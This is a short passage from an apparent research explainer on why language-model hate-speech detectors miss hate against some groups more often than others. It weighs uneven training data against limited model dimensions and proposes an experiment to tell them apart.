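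Models missed hate against some groups more often than others even when the wording was the same, so the targeted group did affect whether a model recognised hate. This could be because some groups appear less often as targets in the training data. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar pattern in chat models, which often gave prominent racial and religious groups more protection than disabled people. Random interference would not be expected to favour prominent groups, but a shortage of dimensions might, because Guo and colleagues' toy models were more likely to leave out rare features. Researchers could test whether uneven data or a shortage of dimensions explains the misses by adding examples of hate against the neglected groups, keeping the network's width fixed, and checking whether the misses disappear.
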